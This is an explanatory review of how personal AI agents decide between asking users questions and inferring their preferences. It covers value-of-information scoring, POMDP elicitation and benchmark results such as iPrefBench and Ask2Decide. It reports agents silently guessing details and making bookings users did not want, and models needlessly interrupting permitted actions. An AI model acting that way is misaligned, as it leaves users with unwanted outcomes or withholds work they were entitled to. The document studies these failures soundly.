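| Posterior after yes | 5.5% | 17.5% | 34.0% | 42.9% |
| Posterior after no | 47.7% | 33.7% | 14.6% | 4.1% |

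The average w starts at 65 euros, so without asking, the agent would book the late flight. A yes raises the average to 84 and a no lowers it to 43, so after a no the agent switches to the early flight.

We can score the question by how much it reduces the user's expected loss from the agent not knowing w. Before the question, that loss is 12.50 euros, because a user with a w of 20 would overpay by 40 euros and one with a w of 50 would overpay by 10. It falls to 3.97 euros after a yes and 4.96 after a no, an average of 4.43 weighted by how likely each answer is. The question is therefore worth about 8.07 euros.

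In *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska et al., 2000), the agent stops asking when the expected loss falls below a preset threshold. The cost of a question is a sensible threshold, because even a perfect answer can't recover more than the expected loss. If a question costs the user the equivalent of 7.50 euros, the agent should ask this one and then stop, whatever the answer.

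Other stopping rules leave out the burden of asking. *VISTA* (2026), a method that infers people's values from a few survey answers, stops when the best remaining question scores below a set fraction of the best first question's score for that user. This adapts the number of questions to the person. But if the first question was barely worth asking, the method can still ask several more that are worth even less.

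### Two ways to score a question

The 8.07 euros is the question's value of information, V(after asking) − V(now). The main alternative is information gain, which measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty, whether or not the agent then acts differently. It measures uncertainty by entropy, in bits. For a belief b that gives each possible user θ the probability b(θ), the entropy is

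H(b) = −Σ b(θ) × log₂ b(θ)

Entropy is 0 when the agent is certain and 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely. The information gain of a question q is the entropy now minus the average entropy of the belief b_y that the agent would hold after each answer y:

IG(q) = H(b) − Σ P(y) × H(b_y)

This quantity is also called the mutual information between the answer and the user's preferences. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, use the fact that it can be rearranged:

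IG(q) = H(answer) − Σ b(θ) × H(answer | θ)

The rearranged version is easier to understand, and easier to compute because the agent doesn't have to update its belief for every possible answer to every possible question. A question scores well when the agent can't predict the answer but each kind of user would answer with confidence, and it scores zero when everyone answers at random.

The two scores can rank questions in opposite orders. Suppose the agent has no idea whether the user wants a window or an aisle seat, and a wrong guess loses them 2 points. It also thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the user cares most about sleep, as in the earlier example. If the user answers reliably, the questions compare like this:

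| | Chance that the agent guesses wrong | Loss from a wrong guess | Information gain | Value of information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Window or aisle? | 0.5 | 2 | 1 bit | 1 |
| Save 60 euros or leave at 11:30? | 0.2 | 80 | 0.72 bits | 16 |

An agent that maximises information gain asks about the seat, although the departure time matters sixteen times as much. If each question carries a 5-point penalty, the seat question isn't worth asking for this flight. Less reliable answers don't change the ranking. If the user answers correctly 90% of the time, the seat question yields 0.53 bits and is worth 0.8 points, while the departure question yields 0.36 bits and is worth 11.2 points.

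Vendrov and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms, arguing that often only a small part of what an agent could learn about someone affects what it should recommend. Houlsby and colleagues accept that good decisions are the ultimate aim, but point out that scores based on decisions can be very hard to compute, and that a learner may not know which decisions it will face. The second point applies to a personal agent whenever it learns something it could use again.

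Computing the value of information is difficult in a large shop, where a million products make about 500 billion pairs that an agent could ask a customer to compare. Vendrov and colleagues instead search for the most valuable comparison among imaginary products, whose features can vary smoothly, and then substitute the nearest real products. An older shortcut, by Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier, starts with any pair the agent could ask about. The agent works out what it would recommend after each possible answer, replaces the original pair with those two recommendations, and repeats the process. If users answer without error, the swap never makes the question less valuable. This suggests that a personal agent should ask people to choose between options it would actually book.

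Some recent systems use a compromise. *VISTA* scores a question by how much it reveals about the answers the system has to predict, rather than about the person in general. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) scores a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about how the user would rank the available options, which in this case are investment portfolios. Neither score counts facts about the user that don't affect those answers or rankings. But in a score based on ranking uncertainty, swapping two nearly equal portfolios still counts as much as swapping a good one and a terrible one.

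### When no single question is worth asking

Both scores so far are calculated as if the agent could ask only one more question. Suppose the user could also get to Lisbon by overnight train. The train is worth 100 to someone who sleeps well on trains and is free the evening before, and nothing to anyone else, while a flight is worth 60 to everybody. The two conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, so the train has an expected utility of 25. If the agent asks about one condition and the user says yes, the train's expected utility rises to 50, but the flight is still better. Neither question can change the booking by itself, so each has a value of zero.

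Together, the two answers can change the agent's choice. If both are yes, which has a one-in-four chance, the train beats the flight by 40 points, so asking both questions gains an average of 10 points before any deduction for asking. Each question deducts 5 points, and the agent needs the second only if the first answer is yes, so the average deduction is 7.5. Asking therefore leaves the user 2.5 points better off on average, but an agent that evaluates one question at a time will not ask the first.

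*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives a larger example with seven outcomes. The agent knows that the user rates the seventh between 0.7 and 0.8. The other six form a ring. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes and dislikes the other four, but the agent doesn't know which two. It can choose the seventh outcome or gamble on any neighbouring pair, with an even chance of each outcome in that pair. One reliable answer can at best narrow the six possible pairs to two. The best gamble is then worth about 0.73, just below the 0.75 expected from the seventh outcome. An agent looking one step ahead therefore asks nothing and chooses the seventh outcome. Two or three well-chosen questions would identify the pair and raise the expected utility to about 0.95, with a penalty of only 0.02 per question.

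Boutilier's solution is to value a belief by the best thing the agent could do from there, including asking more questions:

V(b) = the larger of
- max over a of Σ b(θ) × U(a, θ)
- max over q of [Σ P(y) × V(b_y) − cost of q]

The first line is the value of acting now, and the second is the value of asking. V appears on both sides because the value of a question depends on what the agent could ask next. This makes elicitation a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a series of decisions in which something important is hidden, in this case the user's utility function.

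The formula is hard to solve because the number of possible conversations grows quickly. Boutilier approximated V in advance, which took a computer of the time over three hours for a problem with four outcomes. The program could then choose its next move in hundredths of a second, but it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions because the approximation was too rough. Vendrov, Boutilier and colleagues later went back to choosing one question at a time. Tiwari and colleagues take a middle course, with the option of looking ahead to the follow-up a question would make possible.

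Information gain does better here because each of the train questions yields a full bit, so an agent using that score would ask them. However, it would score the question about the window seat just as highly. An agent can catch cases like the train with little computation by first valuing questions one at a time and then, if none is worth asking, valuing them in pairs.

### Comparisons and open questions

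In most of these methods, the agent asks people to compare two options. People can answer quickly, and the agent can use the logit formula to interpret their answers, but each answer provides at most one bit of information, compared with up to two bits for a choice among four options. Comparing whole options can also be tiring, especially when an agent reads them aloud, so Vendrov and colleagues let the agent mention only a few features of each.

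*Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (Biyik, Yao and colleagues, 2023) adds questions about qualities that have no official definition, such as "Would you like something more thought-provoking than these films, or less?" The system estimates what "thought-provoking" means from how people tag films, and it treats the answer as weaker evidence when the tags are sparse or inconsistent. An AI agent that books travel would need a similar method for words like "quiet" or "central".

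An open question can reveal something unexpected, like the lunch meeting in Lisbon, but the agent then has to use the reply to update its belief. In Tiwari and colleagues' system, a language model scores how strongly a free-text remark bears on each preference being tracked, and the system uses the scores to adjust the same belief it updates after comparisons. Users can also state rules, because no weight on price can express "never put my savings into a single company". A rule can be a hard constraint or only count against options that break it.

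Because all these kinds of question shared one scale, an agent that always picked the highest score tended to favour kinds that were expected to provide a lot of information but rarely did. Tiwari and colleagues had to correct the scores for how much recent questions had actually reduced the system's uncertainty.

### Adding a language model

Older elicitation methods needed someone to list the relevant features by hand. Language models can list features for almost any subject and ask questions in plain language, but they are worse at tracking how much each feature matters. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines a language model with a Bayesian model. In its system, OPEN, GPT-4 lists ten features of news articles and ranks them by likely importance, which supplies the prior. The Bayesian model picks the comparison with the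 highest information gain, and GPT-4 writes it as a question with two sample articles. The Bayesian model then uses the answer to update its estimate of how much each feature matters.

About 40 people tried each version of the system. They answered questions for five minutes and then chose between 15 pairs of real articles, while the system tried to predict their choices. OPEN improved its predictions more, or more quickly, than GPT-4 did when it asked and predicted alone. Both halves of the system seemed to matter. Predictions were worse when GPT-4 made them from OPEN's own questions and answers, and also when participants had to read the comparisons as raw lists of features. ("I was thoroughly confused," one of them wrote.)

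OPEN came out ahead because its Bayesian model, which could only use comparisons, predicted much better than GPT-4. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions worked far better than comparisons, so the result doesn't show that comparisons are the better kind of question. Handa and colleagues also found that participants' own rankings of the features predicted their choices poorly. If someone ranks price first, an agent still can't tell how much more they would pay for a better departure time.

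In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) deal with users the agent knows nothing about. Their method, CAPE, relies on correlations between preferences. For example, someone who doesn't want a conversational tone will often want formal definitions. CAPE learns these patterns from the complete profiles of other users, so one answer also changes its predictions about preferences it never asks about. They tested it on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems, with language models playing users who differed in how they wanted the answer explained. Each user cared about only two to four of the 15 features CAPE could ask about, and it had five questions. GPT-4.1 then wrote an answer to suit the predicted profile.

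In this table, 0% means the answer suited the user no better than one written without any information about them, and 100% means it suited them as well as one written from their full profile.

| | Medical | Maths | Social | Common sense |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Language model told to ask informative questions | 22% | 29% | 31% | 18% |
| Language model trained to ask by trial and error | 71% | 76% | 71% | 55% |
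| No questions, assume an average user | 73% | 74% | 82% | 72% |
| CAPE | 77% | 80% | 87% | 78% |

CAPE averages 80.8% and the trained language model 68.5%, although CAPE's belief model has about 12,000 parameters and the language model has 8 billion. The trained model needed from 2.5 to more than 15 times as many questions to match CAPE. On the maths problems, it ended up asking every user the same questions in the same order.

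As the third row shows, assuming an average user and asking nothing beat the trained model on three of the four subjects. CAPE's five questions improved on that assumption by only four to six percentage points. Bose and colleagues don't subtract a penalty for asking, and with any realistic penalty some of those questions might not have been worthwhile. Most of the improvement came from knowing which preferences go together. Without those patterns, performance stayed close to the average-user guess. Choosing questions adaptively instead of at random saved only about one question in six. A company that wants better questions should perhaps put more effort into its prior than into its scoring formula.

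Tiwari and colleagues also base their prior on a survey of real investors, matching each new user to similar people in it, whereas OPEN relies on a language model to identify which features matter. In tests with simulated investors, their system recommended better portfolios in the first few turns than OPEN, another Bayesian system called PEBOL, or a language model alone. Its mixture of question types made it less stable later in the conversation. For a personal agent, the better early recommendations seem worth that instability, because few users will answer more than a handful of questions before a booking.

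### Users who differ from the average

A prior learned from other people works worst for someone who isn't like them. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study this with a simple mathematical model. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups, whose typical members want opposite things. Each preference departs from the group's pattern with probability p. The agent asks about k of the preferences and guesses the rest. If it gets B of them wrong, the user's utility is

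U = n − k − B

so a question costs as much as a wrong guess. The best policy is to work out which group the user probably belongs to and then fill in the remaining preferences to match.

With ten preferences, p at 0.1 and groups of equal size, an agent that asks nothing gets half the preferences right, and the user's expected utility is 5. Asking one question raises it to 7.4, because the answer usually reveals the user's group and the agent then gets 82% of the other nine preferences right. Asking three questions brings it back down to 6.1. Park and colleagues prove that with equal groups and more than two preferences, there is always some level of p at which asking one question is best and another at which asking none is best. For ten preferences, one question is better than none whenever p is below a third. Above that, knowing the user's group doesn't improve the agent's predictions enough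 to justify asking.

If 90% of users belong to one group, the best policy is to ask nothing, because guessing what the majority wants gives an average of 8.2, while asking one question gives 7.4. But under this policy, a typical member of the majority gets 9 and a typical member of the minority gets 1. The agent serves the minority badly even though it has the exact proportions, because the minority is too small to justify questioning everyone.

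Whoever sets the agent's policy could give more weight to the users who do worst. In the model, a moderate concern for inequality can justify asking more questions. It can also justify hedging, such as planning an itinerary with both museums and restaurants so that nobody gets a trip they dislike entirely. If the concern is extreme, the best number of questions falls back to zero, because every question burdens every user and even a well-informed guess can be completely wrong for somebody.

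Park and colleagues also tried the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, treating each person's top two as the ones they liked. When each question reduced utility by 0.3 of a correct guess, average utility was highest after four questions. The best number of questions rose to nine with a strong concern for inequality and to all ten with a still stronger one, and in this test it never fell as that concern grew. Average utility didn't rise above its starting level until the third question, so an agent that looked only one question ahead would have asked nothing.

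### Answers that are useful again

Asking the seat question loses 5 points and gains 1 point per flight, so for a single flight the agent should guess. But most people who fly once will fly again, and the agent can store the answer. After five flights the gains equal the loss, and from the sixth flight on the user is better off for having answered. An agent that considers each flight separately never asks, because it always compares a loss of 5 points with a gain of 1.

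Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, call the problem of choosing such questions active preference acquisition. They value a missing preference m by what it adds to all the tasks still to come:

PPV(m) = E[Σ ΔU(task; m)] − λ × C_ask(m) − β × C_risk(m)

PPV stands for prospective personalization value. ΔU is how much better the agent would do a task if it knew m, and the sum runs over the future tasks. C_ask is the effort of answering. C_risk is the risk of disclosure, which is higher for sensitive information, and λ and β set how heavily these two terms count. C_ask applies even if the user refuses to answer, but C_risk applies only if they reveal something.

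Their Proposition 1 has three parts. First, if the gain from knowing m is less than the cost of asking at every task the agent reaches, an agent that values only the current task never asks about m, however long it works for the user. Second, the PPV is positive exactly when the gains from all future tasks add up to more than the cost. Third, if every relevant task brings the same gain, asking is worthwhile when the expected number of such tasks exceeds the cost divided by the gain. In the seat example, that means more than five expected flights. These results follow almost directly from the definitions, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and how often such preferences come up is a harder question.

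To find out, they built a test with simulated users who each have 27 preferences and other attributes, about half of them hidden from the agent at first. The agent handles a series of tasks of 16 kinds, including flights, restaurants, gifts and meetings, and each task has a utility between 0 and 1. Over 20 tasks, 34.4% of the missing preferences that were worth learning, and that the agent was able to ask about, were worth learning only because the agent could reuse them in later tasks. An agent that considered only a preference's value for the current task learned 5.1% of these, while one that estimated their PPV learned 80.3%.

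The 5.1% is above zero because one answer can make another more valuable. In one case, knowing a user's favourite cuisine was worth 0.070 for a restaurant booking, less than the 0.075 penalty for asking. Once the agent knew how far the user was willing to travel, knowing the cuisine was worth 0.095, so it asked about cuisine.

Over ten tasks, the approaches compared like this for 180 users:

| | Questions | Utility from tasks | Utility after costs |
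|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ask about everything | 13.5 | 7.263 | 4.918 |
| Ask what a language model thinks is most worth knowing | 11.3 | 7.080 | 5.631 |
| Never ask | 0 | 6.289 | 6.289 |
| Value the current task only | 2.0 | 6.853 | 6.664 |
| Value future tasks (PPV) | 3.7 | 7.109 | 6.755 |
| Best possible, knowing the answers and the future | 2.1 | 7.265 | 7.058 |

Asking about everything did worse than never asking. It improved task results by a total of 0.97, but the penalties for questions and disclosures added up to 2.35. Those penalties are assumptions, so the exact gap doesn't mean much, but they would have to be below about 42% of their assumed size for asking about everything to beat never asking. Leaving the choice to a language model didn't help much either. The model asked about all the "distractors" in the test, details that sound personal but never affect a task, such as a favourite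 colour.

The advantage of valuing future tasks is real but modest. Over ten tasks it was 0.091, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Over 20 tasks it was 0.263 and significant among the 120 users who had at least one preference worth asking about only because the answer could be reused. A much simpler rule, which asked about whatever could make the biggest difference to some kind of task, scored 6.683 without demanding more of the user. The agent did just as well when it assumed that every kind of task was equally likely as when it forecast what the user would do next. The tasks may have been too regular for a forecast to matter, and the test used only one language model, the fairly small Qwen3-8B.

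Taking disclosure into account, on the other hand, had little effect on the utility from tasks. Removing the disclosure term changed that utility by only 0.007, but the agent's questions then exposed users to about 60% more disclosure risk. When several questions would help about equally, the agent might as well choose the least intrusive one.

The best possible policy in the table learned 44.9% of the preferences that were worth learning only if they would be reused, while the PPV agent learned 80.3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that their agent still asks too much. The best possible policy also never needed to ask about these preferences before the first task that used them. An agent booking a hotel can therefore wait until the user wants a flight to decide whether to ask about aeroplane seats, and it should take later flights into account when it does.

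Stored answers also go out of date, and Wang and colleagues don't account for this when they use the PPV formula. If there is a 10% chance after each flight that the user's taste in seats has changed, and an outdated answer is worth nothing, the total expected gain from the seat question first exceeds the 5 points lost by asking it on the seventh flight instead of the sixth. At 20%, the total never exceeds 5 points, however often the user flies.

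## How well do current agents choose between asking and inferring?

Researchers have mostly tested agents without giving them a formula for deciding when a question is worth asking. The language model gets a task, a way to contact the user and perhaps a sentence about when to do so, but otherwise has to decide for itself. In the results from autumn 2026, agents asked far too little in some tests and asked unnecessarily in others, even though some of the models were the same.

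### Phone tasks with two kinds of gap

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) tested agents on the simulated iPhone of a fictional user, Jordan Avery, with 26 apps. The agent starts with a log of 3,051 past events, such as restaurant bookings, payments and workouts. It then gets one of 130 short requests, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow".

Every detail missing from a request is either inferable or ask-only. Avery's past bookings show which restaurant is the usual one, so the agent should infer that. The log doesn't show when Avery wants to eat tomorrow or with how many people, so the agent has to ask. A language model plays Avery and answers only what the agent asks. Human reviewers checked each detail's classification and, where possible, gave ask-only details values that differ from the app's defaults, so an agent that leaves a booking form's defaults unchanged will usually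 get something wrong.

An agent completes a task only if it carries out every action and gets every detail right. Ning and colleagues also scored the agent's questions on recall and precision. Recall is the share of ask-only details that the agent asked about, so an agent that never asks scores zero. Precision is the share of its requests for information that revealed a new ask-only detail, so an agent that asks about everything scores low.

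| | Tasks completed | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Recall | Precision | Questions per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% | 0.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% | 0.15 |
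| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% | 0.21 |

The agents made the booking or the payment, but often with a detail Avery didn't want. Working the phone was a smaller problem. Claude Opus 5 carried out 91.6% of the required actions, and the weakest model carried out 77.5%.

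All seven agents scored 25 to 46 points lower on ask-only details than on inferable ones. Tasks contained an average of 0.89 ask-only details, but even the agent that asked the most averaged only 0.35 questions per task. Between 23% and 40% of the agents' requests for information were also unnecessary, though their questions were nearly always specific and easy to answer.

Some agents also got details right by luck. Kimi K3 got 39.3% of the ask-only details right after asking about only 15.9% of them. The two figures are averaged slightly differently, but that probably can't explain so large a gap. A user who saw only the finished bookings would overestimate how much Kimi K3 had learned about their preferences.

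Ning and colleagues manually reviewed the failed runs of Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. In some, the agent never noticed that there was anything to decide. For example, when booking a round trip for "a few days coming up", one agent accepted the dates the app had filled in. In others, the agent noticed the gap and guessed. When Avery asked for a ride with friends, the agent assumed a group of at most four and booked a car with one seat too few. Qwen3.8-27B often considered whether to ask in its reasoning, then justified guessing instead.

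Agents made similar mistakes with details they could have inferred. When Avery asked an agent to start recording "my usual morning workout", it found a long record of morning runs and started recording a run, even though the log showed that Avery had switched to cycling a month earlier.

Giving Qwen3.8-27B more of the log made it better at inferring but worse at asking. It got 35% of the inferable details right with no history and 63% with the 50 events most relevant to the request. Adding the remaining 3,000 events didn't improve this. Its recall on ask-only details fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. A long record of someone's habits seems to make a model more likely to guess about things the record doesn't contain.

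In the 13 tasks where Avery's preferred option was unavailable, the agents asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual, and every agent got more of the ask-only details right. Even then, they didn't always ask. One agent searched in ten different ways for a ribeye steak that the shop didn't have, although Avery would have accepted a New York strip. An agent can't finish an order for a steak that is unavailable, but it can submit a form without knowing the party size because the form already has a number in it.

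### What happens when agents have to consider asking

Ning and colleagues then tested two models with a separate step before the task. Each model had to read the request and the log, list the details it couldn't settle from the log, and write a question about each one.

| | Sonnet 5, as before | Sonnet 5, with the extra step | Qwen3.8-27B, as before | Qwen3.8-27B, with the extra step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
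| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Inferable details right | 74.2% | 73.9% | 62.1% | 66.0% |
| Ask-only details right | 41.5% | 82.0% | 29.4% | 65.0% |
| Recall | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |
| Questions per task | 0.24 | 1.37 | 0.21 | 0.84 |

With the extra step, Sonnet 5 asked about most of what it needed, but more than half of its requests were unnecessary. The benchmark doesn't penalize questions, so its scores don't show whether this was an improvement overall. Sonnet 5 asked roughly eight extra questions for each extra task it completed, and Qwen3.8-27B asked roughly seven. If each question reduces the value to the user by 5 points, as in the Lisbon example, the extra step is worthwhile with Sonnet 5 when a completed task is worth at least 39 points more than a failed one. A flight booking probably meets that threshold,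 but a grocery order may not.

The step did not improve Sonnet 5's inferences. The model still got about a quarter of the inferable details wrong, which helps explain why it failed nearly half the tasks even after asking much more.

These figures come from one invented user, Avery, whose data reviewers edited wherever the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed. Real mailboxes are messier, so inferring is probably harder in practice than here. The test is also small, so the three-point difference between Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro amounts to four tasks. None of the seven models tested was from OpenAI. But the gap between ask-only and inferable details appears in all seven, so it is unlikely to be an accident of the sample.

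### Do agents ask about the facts that matter?

An agent can also ask about something only the user knows and find that the answer makes no difference. Ask2Decide, the test described in *From Questions to Decisions*, measures how well agents avoid this in 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans or assigning nurses. The agent gets a request and the organisation's records, but has to ask an operator, who is either a person or a language model, for facts about that day that the records lack.

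A solver calculates the value of each hidden fact as its minimax regret, which is how much the safest plan could still lose if the agent didn't know whether the fact was true. Some facts that sound important have no value by this measure. In a task about blending sweets, the records give the wrong price for glucose syrup. The true price lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so there is no point in asking about it. The true price of maltose does change the blend.

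The useful facts often have a "twin", a fact of the same form about something else that leaves the best plan unchanged. In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. The best plan changes if vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, but not if vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40. An agent that thinks about its plan before asking should learn more of the useful facts than of their twins, while one that asks at random should learn equal shares of both.

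The operator answers only specific questions, so a general one such as "any other constraints?" gets no answer. The agents were told that their first plan would count and that they should ask questions before making it.

| | Questions per task | First plans that couldn't work | Useful facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
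| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the same models had all the facts from the start, only 5% to 28% of their first plans were unworkable. Most of the failures in the table therefore came from facts the agents hadn't found out rather than from bad planning.

The three models that asked regularly learned the useful facts only 5 to 11 percentage points more often than the twins. The operator had volunteered some of those facts, but the difference is about the same if we count only what the agents asked about. The difference disappeared on the 17 tasks in the largest of the test's five groups, which involve keeping track of many flights, ships or clients. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task in that group and learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the twins, so it would have done about as well by choosing its questions at random.

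The agents' failures are partly excusable because the test is hard. The value of one fact can depend on others, as with the overnight train to Lisbon. In the two-vehicle task, a 25-minute limit per ride changes nothing if the agent knows only the records, but it matters once the agent knows everything else. The test also forbids open questions, which makes it harder than most real conversations, where a sensible human planner would start by asking "Is anything different today?" and a helpful dispatcher would answer. The rule exists because one such question could reveal everything at once, but it means that the failure rates may not carry over to talkative users.

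If the operator rejected a plan, the agent could revise it up to twice. This helped every model, including the one that hardly asked anything. GLM-5.3 Flash's plans were unworkable on 98% of tasks at first and on 58% after revisions. An agent can reach a decent result by trial and error, which is fine for a draft timetable but not for a nonrefundable ticket.

### Simulated users and real ones

Nearly all these tests use a language model to play the user, because people are too slow and expensive for thousands of runs. *From Questions to Decisions* is unusual in comparing simulated users with real people. Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions, covering 22 of the tasks. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for a simulated user given the same notes and ordinary instructions. People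 tended to reject the plan or give a hint and leave the agent to work out the rest. Their replies were also shorter, at 24 characters against the simulated user's 35.

*From Questions to Decisions* cites earlier comparisons that found simulated users make agents look better than they are, but its own results are more mixed. The 43% and 7% apply only to replies after a wrong plan. Before that point, the agent seems to have done better with people. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced an unworkable first plan in 32.9% of its sessions with people and in 48.5% of its runs with the simulated user. Only after the revisions did it do slightly better with the simulated user, with 6.1% of final plans unworkable, compared with 7.6% with people.

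The researchers used the recorded sessions to build a second simulated user, which wrote short replies and withheld the correcting fact about as often as people did. This second user played the operator for the results in the table above. On 24 tasks, replacing the ordinary simulated user with this one raised the number of unworkable first plans from 14 to 16 and the number of perfect final plans from 17 to 20. The choice of simulated user therefore changes the scores but not the main finding that agents plan much worse when they have to ask.

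The human volunteers also differed from typical users in that they had the relevant facts written down in front of them and software that checked each plan.

Ning and colleagues checked 89 answers from Avery, their simulated user, and found that 96.6% were accurate and stuck to the question. This confirms that the model follows its instructions, but many real users, asked what time they want to eat, would also say that there will be four of them. Others might not reply at all. An agent that asks one question might therefore learn more from a real user than from Avery, or learn nothing.

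### Questions nobody needed

The opposite mistake appears in Li and colleagues' experiment, which is based on their shared-action rule. They tested four models on 4,320 problems that involved dividing up objects, scheduling meetings, choosing an apartment or pairing people off. The problems come in pairs with the same kind of missing information. In one problem, the missing information prevents a decision, while in the other, the same action is right whatever that information turns out to be. The model had to choose whether to act, ask about a preference, ask what the group is trying to achieve, or propose a change to the requirements.

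GPT-6 Astra chose correctly 92.6% of the time. Half of the problems called for acting without asking, and 303 of its 321 errors were on these. It interrupted the user unnecessarily on 14% of them, and made errors on less than 1% of the problems where it needed to ask. Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 errors, 468 of them on problems where it should have acted. Its error rate was 22% on those problems and 4% on the ones where it needed to ask.

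Models chose differently when told exactly what an answer had to contain. Li and colleagues built another 540 pairs in which certain superficial clues, such as the number of options, couldn't give the answer away. GPT-6 Astra got both halves right in 76.7% of pairs under the original instructions, and in 98.3% when the instructions also listed the fields to fill in and what belonged in each. The facts of the problems were the same in both cases.

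The effect was smaller on a sample of the original problems, where the same change raised the share of pairs that GPT-6 Astra got right from 85.7% to 89.2%. The share reached 95.2% when the model also had to supply evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. This makes sense, because a model that has written down the best action for each possible answer is unlikely to overlook that they are all the same. A personal agent could write these actions down privately before every question. Reminding the models that they were allowed to intervene made little difference once they had the list of fields.

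Unclear instructions about the answer format can also make an agent look less capable than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly identified all 720 problems whose requirements were impossible to meet, but none of those answers passed the full check because they all left out a field that the original instructions hadn't clearly asked for. Clear instructions raised the share of all its answers that passed from 50.8% to 94.4%.

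### Why some tests find too few questions and others too many

Claude Sonnet 5 took part in both experiments. On Avery's phone it asked about roughly a quarter of the details it needed, while on the problems by Li and colleagues it nearly always noticed when it couldn't go ahead and often stopped when it could have. Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both as well, and it too asked for little on the phone and interrupted needlessly on many of the problems about a group's aims. It therefore makes little sense to call either model an agent that asks too much or too little. The differences between the tests explain more:

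| | What the model had to do | How it could ask | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone tasks | Act as the user would, using the log first, and ask if an important detail remained open | One of seven possible actions, at any moment | Too few questions |
| Phone tasks with the extra step | List what the log didn't settle | One question per detail, before starting | Too many questions |
| Planning tasks | Find out what it needed before submitting a plan | Questions about specific things | Poorly chosen questions |
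| Problems by Li and colleagues | Choose one of four responses | Three of the four involved going back to the user | Needless questions |

In the phone tasks, nothing forces the model to consider asking a question. Each screen offers an obvious next tap, and the app has usually filled in the details the model should ask about. The model's instructions also direct it to check the log first. In the problems by Li and colleagues, the whole task is to decide whether to act, and it is obvious that a preference is missing. The model has already noticed the gap and only needs to work out whether it matters, which is the part it finds hard.

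The extra step on the phone is the best evidence for this explanation because it changed the procedure but not the tasks, the user or the model. Once Sonnet 5 had to list what was missing, its main fault changed from asking too little to asking too much.

The tests also differ in what counts as a mistake. Ning and colleagues treat every ask-only detail as worth asking about, while Li and colleagues count a question as a mistake if the answer couldn't change the decision. Neither test penalizes taking up the user's time, so an agent tuned to do well on the phone tasks could annoy users by asking too much. In CoShop, where agents had to teach shoppers about a product, many questions did badly because they came before the shopper could answer them, not because there were too many or too few.

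In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search the web at length and write a report with citations. They first looked at how three junior researchers had rephrased their own questions after a disappointing answer. The researchers had most often left out the scope, such as a period or a place, followed by the precise technical term and then their preferences about the answer. Wen and colleagues removed the same kinds of detail from existing test questions and gave the edited questions to three agents, with no hint that anything might be missing. They sorted the responses by whether the agent asked, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no awareness of a gap.

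Unawareness was the most common result in 34 of the 36 combinations of agent, test and type of gap. GPT-5.4 asked in at most 18% of its runs, and the other two agents in fewer than 5%. When all the important details were missing, answer quality fell by 26% to 65%. The citations were as accurate as before, which makes the problem harder for readers to spot. One question was about using a drug to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question left out the operation, the agent wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score halved.

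In three of the four conditions, agents that stated an assumption lost more quality than agents that didn't notice a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice only the more serious gaps, which would make the comparison unfair. Nobody could correct the assumptions, because each run ended when the agent delivered its report.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng et al., 2026) compares agents' performance on the same tasks with and without a hint that the request might be ambiguous. Its benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, with an average of 2.2 ambiguities planted in each. Under neutral instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked an average of 0.81 clarifying questions per task and got 40.8% of the final answers right. With the hint, it asked 1.40 and got 53.1% right. Average accuracy across ten models rose less, from 28.6% to 33.7%, and Claude Opus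 4.7 did very slightly worse with the hint, although it asked almost twice as many questions.

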